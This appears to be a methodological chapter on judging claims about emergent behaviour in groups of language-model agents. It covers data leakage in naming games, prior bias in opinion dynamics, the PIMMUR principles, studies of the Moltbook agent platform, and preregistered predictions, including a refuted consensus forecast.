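Data leakage would have the same fault as Adler's psychology if it could explain every possible outcome, so we have to ask what it rules out. Suppose first that the models replay a known *outcome*, that the group settles on a particular letter and keeps it. Then the same letter should always win, and a few committed agents should be unable to displace it. Both predictions are wrong. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) make this argument in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, and add that nothing in the literature would lead Llama 3.1 groups to spontaneously abandon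 an established consensus on Q.

The models might instead be following a recalled strategy. GPT-4.1 answered that rational players "lock in" to their first successful choice. In a group, this strategy would prevent consensus. For example, if six agents have their first match on F and four on J, the group stays divided because each agent keeps its letter forever. Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked several models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player, which suggests that the models were not applying research on how conventions spread through populations.

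Adding the agents' usual response to a mismatch, which is to switch, does not produce consensus either. When an agent playing F meets one playing J and both switch, the group contains as many of each letter as before, so a group that always repeated after a match and switched after a mismatch would never agree unless it started in agreement. Consensus must therefore depend on how agents respond to longer and more mixed histories, which the models' answers don't cover.

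A weaker version of the objection remains, which is that the models may have learned from texts about games or people how to respond sensibly to a history of matches and mismatches. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility and don't consider it a problem. They are right if the claim is about agent groups, because the agreement would still arise through interaction without any instruction specifying it. The possibility is more serious if the claim is that language models form conventions the way people do, since the likeness might come from descriptions of people. Even then, having read about the behavior doesn't clearly separate models from people. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students, who have also read the theory, are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

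Contamination is a bigger problem for games with a famous result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that in informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in this game.

### An experiment that would separate recall from interaction

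Barrie and Törnberg say that a completely new game, or control over the training data, would persuade them. With a new game, researchers would first need to know how people play it. Changing the payoffs of the existing game is easier but not decisive. If agents earned points for choosing *different* letters and their groups still converged, recall would be the likely cause. If the groups stopped converging, the agents might be responding to the payoffs, or they might be recalling what textbooks say about the changed game.

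Controlling the training data is more promising. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, which its developers describe as a language model from 1930. Research on naming games began in the 1990s, so such a model can't have been trained on it. An experimenter could find two labels that the model chooses equally often when its memory is empty, register the prediction that nearly all of 40 groups of 24 agents will reach consensus, and then run the groups. If nearly all do, recall of naming-game experiments can't explain the result.

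A failure would be harder to interpret, because a small model trained on old books might not understand the rules. Before the main run, the experimenter should therefore ask it comprehension questions like those Flint Ashery and colleagues asked their agents, such as what a player earns for a given pair of moves, or what it played in round 3. Success would not rule out every kind of prior knowledge either, because the training data could include David Hume's eighteenth-century discussion of how conventions arise.

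### Regressing the final opinion on the initial one

For opinions on a numerical scale, Yang offers a way to measure how strongly the model's prior affects the outcome. The researcher runs several groups with different starting averages and plots each group's final average against its initial one. The slope should be near 1 if the agents average one another's views, and near 0 if the model's prior moves every group to the same final average.

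To calculate the slope, Yang adds to the Friedkin–Johnsen equation a pull of strength $\eta$ towards the language model's prior answer $p$:

$$x^{t+1} = \gamma W x^t + (1-\gamma-\eta)\,x^0 + \eta\,p$$

If every agent has as much total influence as any other, mixing opinions does not change the group's average. Let $m_0$ be the initial average and $m^*$ the final one. When the opinions have stopped changing, $m^* = \gamma m^* + (1-\gamma-\eta)m_0 + \eta p$. Solving for $m^*$ gives

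$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa\,p, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

The slope is therefore $1-\kappa$. The *bias*, defined as the change in the group's average, is $\kappa(p-m_0)$.

For agents with $\gamma = 0.4$ and a prior answer of 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, $\kappa = 0$ if the prior has no effect, and $\kappa = 0.57/0.6 = 0.95$ if $\eta = 0.57$.

| Initial average | Final average, no pull | Final average, strong pull |
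|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.25 |
| 80 | 80 | 8.75 |
| **Slope** | **1** | **0.05** |

In the last column, a starting difference of 60 points shrinks to 3 by the end. A researcher who ran only the groups starting at 20 might have reported that discussion led the agents to a consensus near 6.

Claude agents discussing the claim that the Earth is flat came close to the extreme case. The slope was −0.07, so $\kappa$ was about 1. A single Claude agent rated its agreement with the claim at about 2, and the groups started at about 48 on average, so the predicted bias was about −46. The measured bias was −46.2.

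Agents that ignore one another and never change their minds also produce a slope of 1, so the researcher has to check separately that opinions within each group moved closer together. A slope near 0 can occur even when groups end up away from the model's prior. For example, Llama 3.1 groups end on M whether everyone starts by choosing Q or M, but a fresh agent chooses M only about half of the time. The researcher therefore also has to measure the prior in isolated agents. A mismatch between that prior and the point where groups end up is a sign of collective bias.

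### Debatable claims and settled facts

Yang applied the test to Chuang and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that an inherent bias towards accuracy caused consensus among language-model agents. Yang made new runs with four 2026 models on six claims, five for each pairing of model and claim. The results can show whether the explanation holds for these models, but not what happened in the original groups.

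| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Social media | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Safety of GM crops | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

The numbers are biases in points on the 100-point scale. On the first four claims, agents from all four models stayed almost exactly at the average of their starting opinions. On vaccines and the flat Earth, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents moved far towards the accurate answer regardless of the group. Gemini agents averaged on these claims too, so a group that began by largely agreeing that the Earth is flat would still largely agree at the end. Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues' explanation merges two mechanisms, averaging on debatable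 claims and the model's prior on settled facts, and that the balance between them depends on the model.

Yang's criterion for an artefact is a 95% interval that excludes zero, but ten of the 16 results for the debatable claims also meet it, including all four of Claude's. These biases are 1.5 points or less and hardly matter. DeepSeek's bias of −6.5 ± 1.8 on vaccines also meets the criterion, although Yang describes DeepSeek as averaging on that claim. An acceptance band, such as a bias of less than 5 points in either direction, would have separated large effects from trivial ones and settled whether DeepSeek's result counts as averaging.

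Opinions on these claims can't fall below 0, so the agents might have been stopping at the end of the scale instead of moving towards a prior. Yang tested this with questions whose answers lie well inside the scale, such as what percentage of the Earth's surface is covered by water (about 71). If groups starting at 15 rise to 71 and groups starting at 90 fall to it, the end of the scale can't explain the movement.

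| Model | Slope, water on the Earth's surface (71%) | Slope, water in the body (60%) | Slope, oxygen in the air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Claude | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

How strongly the prior affects a group's answer depends on both the model and the question. Qwen groups reached the correct value on all three questions, whether they started above or below it, while Gemini groups mostly stayed near their starting average. Claude groups' answers did not depend on their starting point for the oxygen question, but largely stayed near it for the question about the body's water content, perhaps because the figure for water varies between people and sources.

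### Six principles for simulated societies

Zhou and colleagues reviewed the literature for a wider range of faults. They derived six principles, abbreviated PIMMUR, from a pilot review of 39 papers. They registered a larger review in June 2026 and applied the principles to 576 studies from 350 papers.

| Principle | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | Identical agents with only a name |
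| Interaction | One agent's output affects another's input | A single agent reads that "ten peers chose A" |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | Each agent acts only once |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the result | An instruction to show confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | The model cannot infer the experiment and its expected result | A textbook game with its usual rules |
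| Realism | The researcher compares results with data on people | Comparison only with a mathematical model |

By their count, 91.1% of studies break at least one principle, and 14 meet all six. They exclude missing information from the percentages, and they regard the reported compliance rates as upper bounds because many papers do not publish complete prompts.

Six language models judged two of the principles. On average, the models recognised the experiment and its purpose in 65.2% of studies. The rate was 84% for studies of conformity but 25% for open-ended agent societies, where the range of possible actions makes the purpose harder to guess. The models also judged that 50.6% of prompts steered the agents.

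The steering figure is uncertain because the model judges disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 found 28% of prompts free of steering, and Gemini 3.7 found 73%. The judges' agreement with human reviewers averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges often flagged personality traits in the prompt as steering, but the reviewers considered them a legitimate way to make agents differ.

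Whether breaching a principle is a fault depends on the claim being made. Zhou and colleagues intend the principles for studies that draw conclusions about people, and exempt studies of how groups of machines behave. A claim about 24 copies of Claude requires identical agents, even though they would be unsuitable stand-ins for a human population. The naming-game experiments are exempt, since Flint Ashery and colleagues explicitly do not treat their agents as substitutes for people. Minimal control and unawareness still matter for claims about groups of machines, because they concern whether the agents' interaction produced the pattern.

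### Which findings survived

To see what the breaches do to results, Zhou and colleagues repeated five published experiments in their original form and in a corrected one.

| Experiment | Main correction | Original form | Corrected form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed it at the end | 33% |
| Social balance | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | 61% of triads balanced | 34% |
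| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Meaning decayed slowly | Meaning decayed faster |
| Herd effect | Discussion replaced a count of peers' answers | Odds of switching about 1.5 times higher | Lower odds |
| Network growth | Conversation replaced counts of friends | A few agents had very many friends | Same pattern |

The fake-news experiment gives the clearest evidence of a result that was written into the prompt. Agents repeated the instruction about confirmation bias in their reasoning and then endorsed the false story. Without that instruction, they often asked for independent verification. Rewording the prompts still left a difference of 16 percentage points between conditions, so the effect does not depend on one phrasing. It may depend on the stories, because the 18 runs in each condition used only six.

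In the telephone game, 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The earlier study told them to pass it on "as accurately as possible", so its finding that they did so is weak evidence of their own tendencies. Zhou and colleagues also found no significant difference between agents with no instruction and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible ($p = 0.079$). That result is not evidence that the two groups behave alike, because showing similarity would require an equivalence test.

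Social balance is the theory that relationships among three people settle into consistent patterns, as when two friends share an enemy. In the original version, agents saw everyone's relationships and often cited the theory by name in their reasoning, which is direct evidence that they recalled it. The correction changed their awareness of the theory, but it also made them work out from conversation who was whose friend, and a program had to convert their written opinions into "friend" or "enemy". Either of these other changes could reduce balance even among agents that had never heard of the theory. To isolate recall, an experimenter could keep the relationships visible and disguise the theory, for instance by describing trade agreements between invented firms.

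Zhou and colleagues write that balance "vanishes" in the corrected version, but the remaining 34% should be compared with a null model. Their runs start from all 64 combinations of the six opinions that three agents can hold about one another. If both members of a pair must agree about their relationship, only five of these combinations are balanced, so random opinions would produce balance about 8% of the time, well below the 34% in the corrected groups.

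The herd-effect correction has the same weakness. A discussion shows what the majority thinks less explicitly than a count does, so we would expect a smaller effect even if the agents did not recognise the experiment.

The main finding of the network experiment held when it was repeated. New agents joined one at a time and chose friends, and a few agents became far more popular than the rest, whether newcomers saw how many friends each agent had or only talked to them. But the repeat used networks of 300 agents instead of the original 2,500, because every newcomer had to talk to every existing member. With so few agents, many different distributions of friend counts can pass a test for the expected shape.

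Zhou and colleagues chose these five experiments partly because they all had published code and broke at least one of the principles of minimal control and unawareness. The proportion whose results weakened is therefore not an estimate of how much of the wider literature would fail. Several of the repeats also used old models, such as GPT-3.5 for the fake news and telephone game experiments, so a claim about current agents would need new runs.

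## Testing claims on live agent platforms

Researchers who run their own agents pay for every message, which keeps most experiments small. On a public platform, thousands of people run agents at their own expense, so researchers can observe much larger groups for much longer.

The best-studied example is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, which opened in late January 2026. Humans were only supposed to watch. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, and the founders joined Meta's AI research division. Agents were still posting in October. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents up to 6 October.

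Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals. At each wake-up, called a *heartbeat*, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed and may comment or write a post in one of thousands of topic communities. The agent's owner can also prompt it at any time.

The agents' owners are supposedly independent, which no laboratory can offer, but this is hard to confirm. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that 106,916 X accounts were linked to agent profiles and that only eight of those accounts controlled more than one agent. But the security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents registered in early February belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The X data cover only agents with a linked X account, and one person can open several X accounts.

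Researchers also lose most of their control. They can't choose the agents' prompts or models, and they usually don't know what these are. Only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile. There is only one Moltbook, so a study of it observes only one group, however many agents take part.

### Different verdicts on the same platform

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, concluded that Moltbook's communities converge on norms and enforce them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no robust socialisation. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that the site looks like a social network but does not function as one, while De Marzo and colleagues found that it shares many regularities with human communities. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, left open whether the agents were imitating human social life or had a different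 kind of social life.

| Study | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | Replies between agents | Average comment depth 1.07; 19.7% of links reciprocated |
| Li and colleagues | No later than 19 February | Change in the content of posts | Stable average; little adaptation by individual agents |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | Recurring kinds of post | A norm in 130 of 189 communities |
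| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Replies, votes and topics | 85.6% of threads flat; 3.3% of links reciprocated |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January–6 October | Distributions of activity and attention | Mostly like human sites, but upvotes grow more slowly than comments |

The studies agree on many of the facts. A comment of depth 1 replies directly to the post, so an average depth of 1.07 means that agents rarely answered each other's comments. A *flat* thread contains only comments of depth 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6% of threads are flat. De Marzo and colleagues report 13.2%, but they counted only threads with at least 25 comments, while the typical thread has two commenters and little opportunity to branch.

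Some differences are due to when the data were collected. In Holtz's data, 94.6% of posts received a comment, but over the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, only 40.4% did. Holtz also found that short chains of contact linked almost all agents (a *small world*). He points out that many agents replying to the same popular posts can also produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence of social interaction.

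Findings about community norms depend on how researchers define them. Feng and colleagues grouped each community's posts by similarity and gave a language model the ten most typical posts from each group. They counted a community as having a norm if the model identified a clear one in at least one group. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the communities they analysed covered nearly all 13. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also found that communities on Moltbook differ less in content than communities on Reddit. A community whose members discuss every topic but often use the same greeting would have a norm by the first definition but no topical focus by the second.

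Meeting either definition does not show that interaction produced the pattern. Agents that run on the same model and read the same community description may write similar posts without reading each other's. A researcher could test this by asking isolated agents to write posts for each community and giving those posts to the same judge.

Feng and colleagues checked their judge against posts from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, which have a fixed format that a simple program can recognise. The judge identified these posts almost perfectly, which shows that it can recognise a template, but not that agents learned the template from one another.

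The researchers' evidence for enforcement is that 305 of the 886 posts about mbc-20 in communities devoted to other topics were complaints about it. Complaining about spam expresses a preference, but to show enforcement, the researchers would also have to show that the complaints reduced the spam.

Li and colleagues define socialisation more strictly, as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. They represented each post as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and found that the average of these lists was nearly identical from day to day, while individual posts remained very different from one another.

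Agents that never interact would produce the same result. Suppose each day's $N$ posts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and two random posts have an average similarity of $s$, where 1 means identical. The similarity between two daily averages is then about

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and 20,000 posts a day, this is 0.9995. The stable average is therefore consistent with the conclusion that little socialisation occurred, but group behaviour isn't needed to explain it.

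One factual disagreement is over whether agents respond to feedback. Li and colleagues report that agents ignore it, while Feng and colleagues report that agents post more after receiving many upvotes. Feng and colleagues calculated the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, and took a share above one half as a sign that the agent had responded to the reward. But the share could also exceed one half if early posts attracted more votes because they had less competition. Attention did become scarcer around 5 February, when the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. A fairer test would compare agents that posted at the same time but received different numbers of votes.

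*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that social life on Moltbook is thin because the agents have no outside task that requires them to work together. If so, test results from Moltbook apply to agents without a shared task, and a claim about agent societies in general would also need to be tested on agents that have one.

### Who is behind the posts?

A pattern is emergent only if no instruction specifies it, but on Moltbook the owners' instructions are hidden. In the platform's first days, agents declared themselves conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. TechRadar cites a CNBC report that humans appeared to have explicitly directed posts. A misconfigured database also let anyone post as any agent until the site was taken offline to fix it.

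Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human-driven posts from autonomous ones by their timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas one prompted by a human should post irregularly. For each agent with at least five posts up to 10 February, Li calculated the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Of these 9,838 agents, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (a coefficient below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1.0), and the rest were unclear. Another 46,094 agents, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

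The method assumes that a regular heartbeat leads to regular posts, but an agent may not post at every heartbeat. If it posts with probability $p$ at each heartbeat, independently of the others, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though no human has intervened. Only agents that post at more than three-quarters of their heartbeats score below 0.5.

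Interruptions can push a regular agent's score above 1.0. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, but one of its 20 intervals lasts 44 hours because the site is offline. The mean interval is 6 hours and the standard deviation is 8.7, so the score is 1.45. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during Li's study, and a calculation that includes that gap would misclassify such agents as human-influenced.

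On 5 February, Moltbook also changed the recommended interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posts every four hours for two days and then every half hour for one day scores 1.17. In the two periods of about three days after the site came back, Li's method classed 47.9% and 39.3% of agents as autonomous, compared with 15.3% for the whole period.

The method also assumes that irregular timing means human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 acted at irregular intervals, yet typically waited less than four minutes between actions. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, half of them within about a hundredth of a second of the one before. So programs that work in bursts also have irregular timing. The comparison with Li's work is inexact because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments, which Li left out.

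*Autoreflection* (2026) describes a prominent agent, eudaemon_0, that posted 6,224 comments in 11 days, 19% of them less than a second after the previous one. Moltbook nevertheless suspended it briefly for failing a test meant to detect humans posing as agents.

Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method because he had no posts of known origin. He reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, he attributes the high share of autonomous agents after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before their human operators did. These accounts contradict each other, and a test that counts either order as support can't show that the method is wrong.

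The 87.7% may also have a simpler explanation. Many of the agents that returned within six hours had also posted before the shutdown, so the 44-hour gap in their posting could raise their scores. Agents that joined later have no such gap.

The classification was also unrelated to promotional language in the posts or to the characteristics of the owners' X accounts. Li takes this to mean that the three signals measure different aspects of human influence, but they would also be unrelated if timing did not measure human influence at all.

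Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Only four of the six originators had a usable timing score. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones 51% of the time ($0.847^4$), so the finding is very weak evidence that humans were responsible.

Other evidence in the paper is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's first ten days of data, nearly all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the second typically followed within 12 seconds. This is hard to explain without a script, regardless of the accounts' posting schedules.

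Timing may reveal when a human intervened, but even a perfect timing test could not show who thought of the content. An owner can instruct an agent to preach Crustafarianism and then leave it alone, and the agent would still post on schedule.

Researchers could test the method by registering their own agents, prompting half of them by hand and letting the rest run on their heartbeats. They would set the required accuracy in advance, then have someone who doesn't know which agents are which classify them. Owners can also provide information. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers interviewed owners about how they guide their agents and whether their instructions had changed.

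### Fixing a prediction on one window and judging it on the next

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that few studies of Moltbook fixed their schedule, measures and controls before collecting data. Most researchers collect the posts first and then look for patterns, so they are as free as laboratory researchers to choose their measures and controls after seeing the data.

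A live platform keeps producing new data, so a researcher can estimate a quantity from one period, register a prediction, and test it on posts made after registration. As with a prediction about an unreleased model, nobody can have seen the results when the prediction is registered.

The later period can show that a claim is wrong, because early patterns on a new platform may not last. In the first weeks, the number of comments per post on Moltbook followed a *power law*, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In eight months of data, De Marzo and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fitted the largest values better. The way attention to a post fades was more stable, with similar curves for posts from seven different months.

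The test has to give every post the same amount of time to gather votes and comments, or the newest posts will look unpopular. On Moltbook the wait can be short, because after 24 hours a post has, on average, 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments that it will have after 72 hours.

The prediction must also specify a dataset, because a prediction about the number of posts could succeed on one dataset and fail on another. Li describes his collection of 226,938 posts up to 10 February as complete, but Feng and colleagues count 356,389 mbc-20 posts on 9 February alone.

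### Rule changes as natural experiments

A *natural experiment* is a change that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes, and compared agents' behaviour in the days before and after each. They conclude that agents respond to hard limits and to steps in the heartbeat checklist, but mostly ignore general advice.

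The clearest case is a limit that took effect on 8 February and allowed new agents three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Older agents could serve as a comparison group because the limit applied only to new ones. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, which is more than the limit allowed and needs checking.

A ban on cryptocurrency promotion shows why a comparison group matters. After Moltbook introduced the ban in its largest community on 14 February, cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of all posts in the community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by about 79%. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 5,100 a day. By that comparison, the ban removed only about 18% of them.

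Changes that coincide are harder to interpret. On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before a post became visible, and also relaxed its advice on following others. Posts rose by 160%, but we can't tell which change was responsible, if either was.

Outsiders rarely know about a change in advance, but they can register a conditional prediction, such as "if Moltbook halves the comment limit for new agents, their comments will fall by at least 30% relative to those of older agents". They should also archive the instruction files and state which versions the prediction assumes. The AITRAP claim about bridges came with neither archived files nor stated versions.

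### A prediction for November 2026

On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has roughly ten times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes on Moltbook grow more slowly:

$$\text{average upvotes} \propto (\text{number of comments})^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.79$$

This exponent means that a post with ten times as many comments has only 6.2 times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues tested and rejected four possible explanations, including hidden downvotes and the popularity of the post's author.

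Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the weak connection between comments and votes to the heartbeat checklist, which told agents to comment but not to upvote. That instruction might explain why votes are scarce, but not the exponent $\beta$. If agents were equally reluctant to upvote every post, upvotes would be lower at every size and $\beta$ would still be 1.

The value of $\beta$ depends on the method. It is 0.79 if the votes and comments of each post are counted when the data-collection program reached it, but 0.67 if all posts are compared at an age of 72 hours. It also ranges from 0.91 for authors with the lowest reputation scores to 0.67 for those with the highest. A prediction that $\beta$ will stay below 0.75 could therefore succeed or fail depending on the choice of method. A testable version is:

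> For Moltbook posts created from 1 to 30 November 2026, the exponent relating average upvotes to comments, both measured 72 hours after posting, will be below 0.83. The test uses the public dataset, spam filter and fitting method of De Marzo and colleagues. A 95% interval wholly below 0.83 supports the claim, and one wholly above 0.83 refutes it. Any other result leaves it undecided. The claim assumes the instruction files in force on 31 October. If Moltbook announces a change to voting, commenting or the ranking of posts, only posts that were already 72 hours old when the change took effect count. If the posts that count cover fewer than 14 days or number fewer than 20,000, the claim is undecided. If the data are unavailable on 31 December, the author withdraws the claim.

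The threshold is about halfway between the 0.67 measured so far and the value of 1 that proportional growth would give. The 20,000-post requirement is modest because the dataset has provided about 90,000 suitable posts a month. The interval comes from resampling whole days, because posts from the same day compete for the same attention and are not independent. The program must reproduce the published 0.67 on the old data before anyone runs it on the new posts.

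This prediction is only moderately risky, because the exponent has been below 1 for eight months. Predicting a value between 0.62 and 0.72 would be riskier. The original prediction would still fail if agents began to vote much as people on Reddit do.

A successful prediction would not show that interaction among agents causes the pattern, because scripts that flood some posts with comments but never vote would also lower the exponent. The spam filter removes the worst cases, which make up 0.8% of posts but contain about half of all stored comments. Less extreme cases remain, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the original poster wrote more than half the comments. Whoever makes the prediction can register a second analysis that leaves out these threads. If the exponent then rises to about 1, a few prolific commenters are the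 likelier explanation.

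## Deciding whether a prediction was refuted

The registrations for the police post and for Moltbook both allow the verdict "undecided", which covers two situations. In the first, the 95% interval crosses a limit of the acceptance band, so the experimenter has too little data, and running more worlds may settle the question. In the second, the conditions that the claim assumes never arose, so the claim was *not tested*, and more worlds of the same kind will not help.

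With enough data, a claim therefore ends up supported, refuted or not tested. The experimenter can reach the verdict by answering four questions in order:

1. Could the test have succeeded? Before the run, the experimenter simulates groups that behave exactly as the theory says, for the planned number of rounds, and applies the decision rule to them. If the rule does not return "supported", it needs correcting.
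2. Did the equipment work? If the parser, the prompts or the model failed, the experimenter fixes the fault and runs new worlds. There is no verdict yet.
3. Did the assumed conditions arise? If they did not, the claim was not tested.
4. Where does the interval lie? Inside the band, the claim is supported, and outside it, refuted.

The order matters because people search harder for faults when they dislike a result. An experimenter who starts with the fourth question may check the parser only if they dislike the answer.

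*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) gives an example of the second question. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another in a simulated market. In the first run, the program could read only 36% of their bets, because many agents reached the length limit before stating one. It replaced the missing bets with bets spread evenly over all outcomes, which produced the pattern of wealth that Qian observed. Registered checks flagged the run, and Qian corrected the output format and reran the market before judging any prediction about it.

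### A forecast about wrong answers

Fukushima's failed prediction shows how much work can remain after researchers decide that a prediction failed. In his experiment, 32 agents based on Llama 3.1 8B judged whether a claim about the climate was true. In each of eight rounds, each agent wrote a two-sentence message defending its current view, read messages from some of the other agents, and judged the claim again.

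One number, $\alpha$, controlled how many senders each agent read, with a larger $\alpha$ giving fewer. For each agent, a program went through the other 31 in random order. If the agent already had $r$ senders, the program added the next one with probability $e^{-\alpha r}$. With $\alpha = 0.435$, this probability was 1 for an agent with no senders, 0.65 for an agent with one, and 0.18 for an agent with four. Agents read an average of 6.4 of the 31 possible senders.

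Before running any groups, Fukushima sent 31,824 queries to single agents with different mixtures of messages. An agent that read $k$ messages, $l$ of them for the correct side, chose the correct side with a probability close to

$$P = \sigma\big(h + \beta_T\,l + \beta_F\,(k-l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that El and colleagues used to turn a sum of influences into a probability. The weight $\beta_T$ is positive, the weight $\beta_F$ is negative, and both get closer to zero as the number of messages grows. The *field* $h$ is the agent's leaning before it reads any messages, and it depends on how the claim is worded.

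A mean-field calculation based on this rule predicted the group's behaviour. If agents read many messages, the group can settle on the right or the wrong answer, depending on where it starts. If they read few, the field has more influence, and in these measurements it usually favoured the correct answer. According to the calculation, the group cannot reach a wrong consensus beyond $\alpha = 0.435$ (with a registered margin of 0.03).

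To locate this point in the experiment, Fukushima looked at groups in which at most eight of the 32 agents started on the correct side. He counted a group as reaching a wrong consensus if no more than 40% of its agents were on the correct side after eight rounds. The registered criterion placed the point at the value of $\alpha$ where the rate of wrong consensus fell below 20%.

| Messages read, on average | Groups | Wrong consensus | 95% interval |
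|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 56 | 98% | 95–100% |
| 8.0 | 56 | 96% | 89–100% |
| 7.0 | 32 | 97% | 91–100% |
| 6.3 | 80 | 91% | 78–100% |
| 5.5 | 32 | 91% | 72–100% |
| 3.7 | 32 | 75% | 44–100% |

The prediction was refuted because every interval lies well above 20%, although the rate did fall as agents read less, as the theory predicts. Across all 1,414 groups, the correct side won less than half the time, whatever the starting split. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the correct answer, it won only 28% to 45% of the time. The intervals are wide because the groups debated only four claims, and Fukushima resampled whole claims to allow for this.

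### Why the forecast failed

The four experimental claims had lower fields than the 17 calibration claims on which Fukushima measured single agents, although he had assumed the two sets would be similar. The calibration claims had an average field of 0.94, at which an agent would choose the correct side about 72% of the time before reading anything. The experimental claims had fields between 0.16 and 0.55, at which it would do so only 54% to 63% of the time.

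This difference was enough to reverse the outcome, because messages for the wrong side influenced agents more than messages for the correct side. When an agent reads eight messages, each correct one adds 0.31 to the sum in the formula and each wrong one subtracts 0.51. An evenly divided inbox therefore contributes $4(0.31) - 4(0.51) = -0.80$. With a field of 0.94, the total is 0.14 and the agent chooses the correct side 53% of the time, so a divided group drifts towards the right answer. With the fields of the experimental claims, the agent chooses correctly only 35% to 44% of the time, and the group drifts towards the wrong answer.

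To check this diagnosis, Fukushima applied the formula to every inbox from the main experiment, using the original message weights and each claim's own field. The predicted probabilities were off by about three percentage points on average, so the original message weights could be reused, but the fields had to be set for each claim. Eight-round simulations with the corrected fields produced wrong consensus in 93% to 100% of the groups in the table, somewhat more than he observed.

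The criterion was also faulty. The figure of 6.4 messages describes where groups end up if they talk indefinitely, but the experiment stopped after eight rounds, and groups near a tipping point change slowly. When Fukushima simulated his original theory for eight rounds, wrong consensus was still at 67% when agents read 6.3 messages, and it fell below 20% only when that number dropped to about five. The registered test would therefore have rejected the figure of 6.4 even if the theory had been exactly right, and running a simulation before the experiment would have shown this.

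However, the short duration does not explain why the original forecast failed. At 3.7 messages, the same simulation gives wrong consensus in 0.1% of groups, against 75% in the experiment. Fukushima also could not have argued that the prediction was untested because the claims lacked the assumed field, since the registered prediction set no condition on the field and he chose the claims himself. He reports the prediction as rejected.

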